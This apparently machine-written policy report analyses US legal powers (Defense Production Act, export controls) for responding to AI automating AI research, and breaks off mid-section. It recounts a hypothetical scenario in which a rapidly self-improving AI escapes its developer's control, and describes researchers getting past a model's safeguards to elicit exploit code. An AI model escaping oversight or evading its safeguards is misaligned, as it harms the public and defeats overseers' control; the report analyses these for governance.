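# Emergency legal powers governments could use after a warning that AI is automating AI research

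## What the warning is and what a government might order

AI research automation means AI systems doing a large share of the work of designing, testing and training new AI systems. That work includes writing the code that trains a model, running experiments, watching long training runs for faults and deciding what to try next. A few years ago human engineers did nearly all of it. The leading developers (chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) now give much of it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Governments worry that this could create a loop in which each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one.

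The warning is credible notice to a government that a company has reached a level of automation of AI research that the government had already marked as dangerous. What the government could lawfully order next depends on powers that legislators wrote mostly for wars, embargoes and shortages.

### How much of the research AI now does

The most detailed outside measurement concerns Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had staff at the company for eleven weeks up to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's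 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers go faster. They added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic's public wording was also more reassuring than its private wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic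 told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is about as close as events have come to the warning, although the threshold was set by the company rather than a government.

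The share of research that AI does is a separate measure from how much AI speeds research up. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Todd's dates are very uncertain because they extrapolate a steep curve from only a few months of data.

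OpenAI's account is more mixed. In September the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. The company's November figures, reported by Udinmwen in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), show that the agents' ability is uneven. They finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

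The main contrary report is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Its first finding on this risk is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, and its second is that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may not conflict, because Kavukcuoglu's term covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker standard than a measurable rise in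 the overall pace of research. But an official who had to certify whether Google had crossed a threshold could support either answer with statements the company made within eight weeks of each other.

Most of the evidence against imminent full automation concerns judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on tasks with checkable answers, public models succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. But when the same METR team asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of invention, in which recent models tried to discover a training technique as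 good as one that human researchers had published and the models had never seen. The best attempts used thousands of dollars of computing and reached 15% of the human method's gains.

### Why days might matter

Governments usually regulate over months or years. The argument for moving faster is that AI could speed up its own development. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study on METR's research pages, cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. If research runs at twice its old pace, four months' worth of progress at the old rate happens during a sixty-day procedure. At ten times the old pace, twenty months' worth does.

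Researchers disagree about whether the loop would run away like that. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks it into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort yields more capable models. Davidson now rates the first link much stronger than before and expects full automation sooner. The second is less certain, because extra labour adds little if every experiment must wait for chips. Labour has already roughly doubled the pace without hitting that limit, which rules out the strongest versions of the objection, but a shortage of chips could still limit progress later. Davidson therefore considers runaway acceleration only moderately more likely than before.

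A second reason to act quickly, even if the loop is weak, is that no later order can recover a model's weights once someone has copied them out of the building. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

But a hasty order could stop the wrong company on ambiguous evidence. It could also stop useful work. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could work on safety and on defences against dangerous AI. These considerations seem to favour issuing short holding orders in the first days and leaving permanent measures until there is better evidence. The length of an order also matters legally, because a law that permits a two-week freeze may not permit one lasting two years.

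### The 2024 preparedness study

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considered a version of this emergency. It examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three hypothetical crises: loss of control of an AI system, theft of a powerful model's weights, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons.

The first begins with AI research automation. One generation of models speeds up a company's research two- to threefold, and the next appears to speed it up tenfold. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the leadership refuses, arguing that a less careful rival would catch up. Researchers understand fewer and fewer of the experiments, and within a few days to a few months the system has far surpassed top human scientists and escaped the company's control. Wasil and colleagues offered this as a plausible story for testing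 the government's readiness and did not claim that it was likely.

The study found that the means of detection were limited. Government testers saw unreleased models only if companies chose to share them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most capable models to report their activities and test results, but did not require them to run any safety tests. The employees in the scenario who noticed the danger did not know whom to call. Among other remedies, the study recommended regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline staffed by trained people, resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, and drills.

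Wasil and colleagues wrote that within 48 hours of detecting the signs, the government should halt further development of the system, secure the weights and convene experts. They thought it would probably nationalise such work later. Their 48-hour list doesn't include a statute that would let an official halt development or secure the weights.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending its reporting requirements. Outside examiners now work inside a leading company, roughly as the study recommended, but they come from a private nonprofit and the company can redact what they publish. In the scenario, an earlier generation of models sped up research two- to threefold, which looks close to METR's central estimate for Anthropic today. The scenario's executives refused to slow down, but in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to do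 so.

### The test case and six orders

This report compares laws by applying them to the same hypothetical case. An American developer has 150,000 AI chips, with 100,000 at two sites in the United States and 50,000 at one site abroad. Its newest model, still unreleased, does most of the company's AI research, and the company is training a successor. The government has received the warning. Nobody has been hurt, nothing has leaked, and the company has broken no law. No developer has reported a model that does this much of its research, but by Todd's extrapolation Anthropic could have one within a year.

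The government might give any of six orders:

- (A) Report what is happening, including how much of the research the model does and how quickly its successors are improving.
- (B) Stop the training run and the internal use of the model. Internal use means running a model inside the company that built it, without offering it to outsiders.
- (C) Keep the weights where they are, with no copying or transfer to another site or another firm.
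- (D) Hand over or lend the compute, meaning the chips and the data centres that house them.
- (E) Withhold the research methods from publication.
- (F) Do the same at the foreign site.

Order B halts both the training run and the company's internal use of its existing model. If the company stopped only the training run, the existing model could go on designing experiments for the next one. Stopping only internal use would let the run finish and produce a stronger model. Order D could serve different ends, such as government safety tests, a state-run project of the kind Wasil and colleagues imagined, or keeping the chips idle. The reason for order E is that a description of how the research works could speed up everyone else's, which is also the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Without order F, the third of the company's chips that are under another country's law would keep running,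 possibly with a copy of the same weights.

### What makes a power an emergency power

An emergency power is legal authority to act faster or further than ordinary law allows, once an official has made a required finding or declaration. Ordinary regulation sets standing rules for a whole class of companies, often after a period of public comment, and those rules apply whether or not there is an emergency. But some ordinary powers are quick and compulsory. For example, a congressional committee can issue a subpoena without declaring an emergency, and Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. A company can refuse a voluntary request. METR got access to Anthropic because the company agreed, and a government that relied on similar consent for order A would have no remedy if the company changed its mind.

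A standby statute is a law passed in advance whose powers stay unused until a defined trigger occurs. It can create an emergency power, but the legislature settles more beforehand than it does in a broad emergency law, which lets an official decide during the crisis whether the facts amount to an emergency. New law on AI research automation could take the form of a standby statute that describes the triggering facts and lists the orders that follow.

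Any emergency power has three parts: a finding that triggers it, the action it permits, and a review that limits it. In a quarantine, for example, a health officer finds that a traveller has probably caught a dangerous disease, the law then permits detention, and a court or senior official can later release the traveller.

In the test case, the finding would have to rest on measurements like METR's, where the choice of method changes the result from 1.1 to 2.9 and the company holds the best evidence. Order A may therefore have to come first, to supply the facts that would justify the others. The permitted act depends on the statute's wording, so a power to demand records would not let the government switch off a data centre, and a power to block a transfer would not cover a model that stays where it is. Review can come from a judge, the legislature, an expiry date or a duty to pay compensation.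 Its timing can matter as much as its strictness, because a judge who lifts a wrongful halt after a month cannot restore the time the company lost, and suspending a justified halt on the second day may let the danger through.

The larger problem is that most existing powers are triggered by a sale, transfer, release or accident. Product-safety law generally applies once a product reaches the market, and incident-reporting rules apply after an incident. Export controls apply when goods or technology move to a foreign place or a foreign person; even the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models worked by restricting who could receive them. In the test case the company has sold and released nothing, and only the staff who built the model use it. The foreign site comes closest to an existing trigger, because sending weights there would be a transfer abroad, which order C could stop. Order B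 has no similar trigger at the two American sites. There the government would need a power based on its own needs, such as national defence, rather than on a sale, transfer, release or accident.

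## The Defense Production Act as a power to compel work and disclosure

The main American law of that kind is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to organise industry for the Korean War. It lets the president direct private companies in the interest of national defence without waiting for a sale, a leak or an accident. Congress let four of the Act's seven original parts, called titles, expire in 1953, including the one that allowed the government to requisition property, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Of the three that survive, Title I lets the president put government orders first and allocate resources. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies, so the government could use it to pay a developer for safety work but not to compel that work. Title VII includes powers to demand information and to approve agreements between competitors.

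The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the Act's definition of national defence extends beyond the armed forces to energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that this ever-wider definition has turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. The broad definition would help the government in the test case, but officials would still have to name a defence need. A model that could break into power grids would fit under critical infrastructure, but the need would be harder to explain for a model known only for doing research very fast.

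### Demands for information

Order A, which requires the company to report what is happening, has the firmest basis in the Act. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI. Commerce has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America reported on a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what holds back 3D printing.

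The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 executive order was a more aggressive use of the power. It applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could threaten national security. They had to report how they trained the models and kept the training secure, who held the weights and how they were protected, and how the models performed in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. By January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department had begun requiring these reports.

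Critics objected that the Act concerns production rather than restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The memorandum calls both arguments legally dubious, and they look weak against a duty to report, which restricts nothing and does not depend on a declared emergency. A better objection is that Biden's order broke with past practice. Earlier surveys recorded an industry's condition at one moment, whereas the order required reports indefinitely. Even the earlier surveys drew criticism from President George H.W. Bush, who said in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses. Nobody had sued over Biden's order when the memorandum appeared, and Trump has since revoked it, so the courts never examined the precedent.

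In the test case, Commerce could subpoena the company's records of how much research the model does, its internal measurements of speed and the full text of any outside evaluation. A single demand after a specific warning would be easier to defend than Biden's indefinite reporting duty. Officials would have to connect the demand to administering the Act, which they could do by explaining that they needed the facts to decide whether to issue orders under Title I. The Act also keeps most information collected this way confidential, which partly answers the objection that disclosure would help rivals.

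The maximum fine for refusing to comply is $10,000, which is trivial for a company with 150,000 AI chips, so officials would have to rely on the prospect of a criminal conviction or a judge's order. The information they want might also not exist yet. Section 705 clearly covers existing records, but it is less clear that it could make the company run new experiments to measure how much AI is speeding up its research. Biden's order did not try to require such experiments.

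### Priority orders and the threat against Anthropic

Section 101, the core of Title I, is titled *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code. It gives the president two main powers. The first is to make a company accept a contract that promotes national defence and perform it ahead of other work. Six federal agencies can issue these priority orders, which are rated either DX or DO. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used priority orders to make companies produce masks and ventilators on the government's timetable.

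Complying with an order under the Act may force a company to break a commitment to another customer. Section 707 protects the company from liability for "any act or failure to act resulting directly or indirectly from compliance", as quoted by the law firm Haynes Boone in *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*. A company that refuses to comply risks criminal penalties, including a fine of up to $10,000.

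Anthropic came close to receiving an order under Title I in February 2026. Its contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted those terms by that Friday. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon later designated it a supply-chain risk.

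The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguished two demands the Pentagon might have been making. One was for Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could describe this as an existing product on new terms, because the weights and capabilities would stay the same. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells and that nobody can buy Claude without them. Rozenshtein thought neither argument was decisive, though the Act's broad wording arguably favoured the government.

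The Pentagon might instead have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model itself. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and it is doubtful that the Act can compel a company to make a new product. Some agencies believe it can, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress should have stated such a power clearly and did not. Commerce's rules also let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless Commerce directs otherwise. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

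Order B, the halt, is neither of these demands, because the government would not be asking for a product and the company would have no contract to perform first. Officials could try to get the same result indirectly by placing so much government work on the company's chips that none were left for training. The Institute for Law & AI memorandum considers a similar order, which would require a developer to put other work ahead of dangerous models. But if the government had no real use for the work, a court could easily see the order as a pretext.

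Threatening to use the Act might achieve more than using it. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's observation that having a power available can give a government enough leverage to get a result through consultation. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands is evidence against relying on this, although the Pentagon was asking the company to abandon two of its stated principles. A developer whose own safety staff were worried might agree to a short halt more readily.

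### When the government must find a shortage

The second power in section 101 lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions seem necessary or appropriate to promote national defence. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers.

Section 101(b) of the Defense Production Act requires a finding of scarcity only when the government uses its Title I powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The president must then find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service describes the scarcity requirement more broadly,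 as applying to all of Title I. If it did, it would be a serious obstacle in the test case, where the government's concern is that there is too much AI research.

The history supports this narrower reading. In 1953 Congress kept the priority and allocation powers for defence production but mostly withdrew them from the civilian market, leaving an exception for severe shortages. Trump's March 2020 order making the scarcity finding for masks and ventilators also authorised control of their distribution to civilians. The Commerce Department's own rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*, follow the same division and require a written scarcity finding and the president's approval only for general civilian distribution.

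An order to one developer about its own data centres needs no scarcity finding, because it would not control general distribution and a data centre is a facility rather than a material. A plan to share out AI chips across the whole American market would need a scarcity finding.

### Whether allocation could idle a data centre

Allocation could arguably be used to carry out order B, because "facilities" in ordinary English includes a data centre. Commerce's rules provide for a "directive", an allocation order that requires a company to do something or refrain from doing it. The rules' examples include stopping production of an item and prohibiting the use of selected facilities. On this reading, Commerce could forbid the company to use its two American sites for training the successor or running the existing model. One directive would cover both halves of order B at those sites, because both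 training and running a model require chips. Every allocation order must have a start date and an end date, which suits a short holding order.

Supporters of this reading can add that allocation has always involved stopping some uses of a resource. When officials reserved copper for weapons, some civilian factories had to go without it.

The power to allocate is hard to use for idling a data centre, because allocating something normally means sharing it out among competing uses, and an idle data centre's capacity goes to nobody. The Commerce Department's rules also permit allocation only if priority orders cannot secure enough supply for national defence, or if using them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. Officials must spread the burden fairly among suppliers, which is awkward when the target is a single company. Before acting, Commerce must prepare a plan that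 identifies the defence programme it is supporting, the quantities involved, the duration and the effect on civilian business. The government could argue that it cannot get enough computing capacity for safety tests, but that would justify taking chips to run the tests, not leaving them switched off.

Commerce wrote these rules and could change them, but the Act requires it to use ordinary rulemaking, which normally includes a public comment period. A government that wanted this power within days of a warning would have to amend the rules beforehand.

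The Act's purpose also weighs against using it to stop a training run. According to the Institute for Law & AI memorandum, agencies in the pandemic used priority orders for their traditional purpose of stimulating production, not to prevent it. Korean War rationing restricted civilian use, but only to supply the military. The government's best reply is that national defence now includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that official guidance on Title I mentions cyberattacks and catastrophic disasters. On that reading, stopping a training run would promote national defence if it prevented such a disaster, even though it produced nothing. The statute's wording allows this argument, but its history offers little support.

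There is also very little precedent. Baker found that the government had barely used allocation since the Korean War, and described the broad wording as the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The memorandum dates the last use to the Cold War, but Rozenshtein describes both the Trump and Biden administrations using the broader Title I powers to redirect medical supplies in the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service also describes the Federal Emergency Management Agency allocating scarce medical goods, so the memorandum probably understates recent use. Redirecting masks to hospitals is still very different from shutting down a research programme.

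Allocation therefore looks like an arguable basis for a halt of a few days but a poor one for a halt of many months. It could work in the short term partly because the company would have reasons to comply at first. Rozenshtein expected that Anthropic, if formally ordered, would comply under protest because of the criminal penalties and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which judges sometimes grant within days. A developer in the test case would probably do the same, since the liability shield would protect it if it stopped. The government might therefore get a halt of a few days even if it later lost the case.

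### Borrowing the chips

Order D, the demand for compute, fits the Act better if the government wants to use the chips. Commerce could issue a "set-aside", which makes a company reserve capacity for future priority orders. For example, it might reserve 30,000 of the developer's 100,000 American chips for government safety tests and then place the orders. A directive could also divert a facility to a different purpose. The company could not charge more than its usual price for the capacity, although it may have no usual price if it has never rented out its chips.

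The company's best objection would be that the government could first send priority orders to other suppliers, such as the cloud companies that rent out AI chips. Commerce's rules allow allocation only if priority orders fail to meet the government's needs or do too much damage elsewhere. Officials would have a good answer if the tests had to run on the developer's own machines, perhaps because moving the weights to a cloud company would create the risk of theft that order C, the ban on copying or transferring them, is meant to prevent.

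Taking 30,000 chips would slow the training of the successor, and taking all 100,000 would stop it at the American sites. A large enough version of order D would therefore achieve much of what order B would. But the government could lawfully take only as many chips as it had real work for. It could also use them only temporarily, because Title I gives it no power to take ownership of the company's property.

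### An agreed pause

Developers that agreed to stop training larger models would risk an antitrust suit, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Section 708 of the Act could protect them. The president must first find that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. Trump used that wording in a memorandum to Hegseth about munitions on June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. After such a finding, the government can consult companies and approve a voluntary agreement between them. A company sued or prosecuted under antitrust law for carrying out the agreement can cite it as a defence.

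The Institute for Law & AI memorandum suggests that such agreements could cover sharing information about dangerous capabilities, joint safety research, and a pause or agreed pace in scaling up training runs. Section 708 seems a more natural basis for a pause than Title I because it covers agreements that "help provide for the national defense", a phrase that doesn't require anyone to supply a product. It would also deal with the executives' excuse in Wasil and colleagues' scenario, that a less careful rival would catch up if they slowed down.

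The obvious weakness is that no company has to join. A developer could stay out and keep training, and it would have more to gain as more of its rivals paused. The antitrust protection is also only a defence, so a company might have to prove in court that its conduct fell within the agreement. The protection would not apply under foreign competition law. The developer in the test case could halt its own training run without antitrust risk, but Section 708 would matter if it was willing to stop only when its rivals did.

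### The December expiry and the reform bill

Most of the Act expires on December 11, 2026. It was due to expire on September 30, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, postponed the date. The bill became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Congress had not passed a replacement by November 30, when Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported that legislators expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. That bill would extend the Act again only if Congress included a clause to do so.

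Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, so a permanent end is unlikely, but it has lapsed for short periods, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. If a warning arrived during a lapse, the government could not make section 705 demands or issue new Title I orders. Voluntary agreements and the liability shield would remain available, because the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that those sections have no expiry date. The government could also still enforce contracts made before the lapse. It is less certain that an earlier order to stop work would survive, because the saving clause covers contracts and other obligations "entered into" under the Act, and a stop-work order is imposed on a company rather than entered into by it.

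A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service reads the House bill as limiting Title I to three situations: a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster, or a public health emergency. Under that reading, the bill would require the president to declare a national emergency before issuing any Title I order in the test case.

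The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) does not go that far. It places the emergency condition in section 101(b), beside the scarcity finding, so both limit only control of general distribution in the civilian market. A national plan for sharing out AI chips would therefore need a declared emergency, but an order aimed at one developer's data centres still would not. The plan would have to end after a year unless the president extended it for up to 180 days.

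The bill would also delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), a smaller edit that might affect the test case more. The president could then issue a priority order or an allocation only after deeming it necessary for national defence. Officials would find it harder to defend a halt ordered on ambiguous measurements, particularly if a subpoena or a voluntary pause was available. The bill would raise the maximum fines under Title I and section 705 to $100,000, still a small sum for a leading AI company.

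## Export controls as a power to restrict who may receive a model

The government has never used the Defense Production Act to stop an AI model, but in June 2026 it took two models offline within hours by using export controls, the laws on what people may send or reveal to foreigners. Export controls appeal to officials who have received the warning because Commerce can quickly restrict a single company by sending it a letter. But the controls require a foreign recipient, and the developer in the test case does not share its model outside the company.

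### Items, licences and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act became law in August 2018. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes it as the permanent statutory basis for the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The regulations mainly cover items with both civilian and military uses. An item can be a commodity (such as a chip), software, or "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something else.

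According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations apply to almost everything in the United States and to American items anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence only if another rule about the item, its destination, its recipient or its intended use requires one.

Sending an item out of the country is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a permanent resident. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled designs to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, it has exported them to Canada. A release happens only when the foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology or source code, or receives it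 in an oral or written exchange. Passing technology to an American inside the United States is not an export.

BIS normally sets licence requirements in public rules, but it can act faster by sending a company an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular item or transaction. The requirement takes effect at once. BIS does not have to seek public comment first because the letter applies existing regulations, which reserve the power to notify companies individually. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters named particular customers that might be involved in weapons programmes, and Commerce often followed them with public restrictions.

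### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

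At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

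Americans could still lawfully use both models, but the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that night. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people can sign up for such services with little more than an email address and easily disguise their location. It adds that nothing in the order would have prevented an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner.

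The two sides disagreed about the danger and about what had happened beforehand. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known. The company later found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

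Other departments did not review the order before it went out. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

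Commerce eased the order in two steps. On June 26, a second letter allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Fable 5 remained restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

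The order lasted eighteen days, and its withdrawal had conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) says that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to keep its commitments.

It also affected companies that had received no letter. That same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This fits poorly with an executive order President Trump signed on June 2. The order created a voluntary review before release and, as the R Street Institute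 notes, ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models.

### Whether a model is "technology"

Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The closest precedent, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered model weights. The Act defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, so Commerce would normally be expected to name that other item, but Lutnick's letter did not name one.

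Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its dangerous outputs and all access to it. Weights fit the definition most easily because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the company's servers when customers use the model, so a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users. Outputs might qualify if they contained, for example, information needed to develop controlled tools for cyberattacks. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models as a whole without identifying any controlled item that their outputs would help someone make.

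It is unclear how much of the Biden rule survives. The Harvard Law Review reports that BIS rescinded it in May 2025, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. In April 2026, the regulations still contained a provision on foreign-produced model weights that referred to the rule's control category. If that category remains legally valid, Commerce might be able to start enforcing it. A letter about weights would then have a firmer legal basis than the June order had.

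### Whether answering a prompt releases the model

The most doubtful claim in the government's case is that letting someone use a model counts as releasing it. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS stated in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and all three were still on its website in June 2026.

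In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. The bill is only modest evidence of this, since legislators sometimes act to settle a doubt rather than to create a new power. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence, because they record BIS's own view and companies have relied on them for years.

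The government's best argument comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A foreign laboratory could send a model a huge number of questions and use the replies to copy many of its abilities. Anthropic has accused foreign developers, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it, although the report had a single source and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it. If answers can transfer a model's abilities, repeated access could gradually transfer the technology. A government that waited for proof might act too late, because it could not take back abilities that had already spread.

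The Harvard Law Review argues, by analogy with ordinary software, that the possibility of distillation should not turn answering a prompt into a deemed export. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. Under the regulations, sharing object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, work back from it to the source code.

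This reply is persuasive for foreign nationals inside the United States, but less so for users abroad, because the exclusion does not cover sending object code out of the country. Even when the user is abroad, though, the company sends an answer rather than the program. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so the risk of it would justify limits on heavy users more easily than a ban on all foreign users.

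### Whether the cited provisions support a bar on all foreigners

Lutnick's letter relied partly on a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement comes close to a ban.

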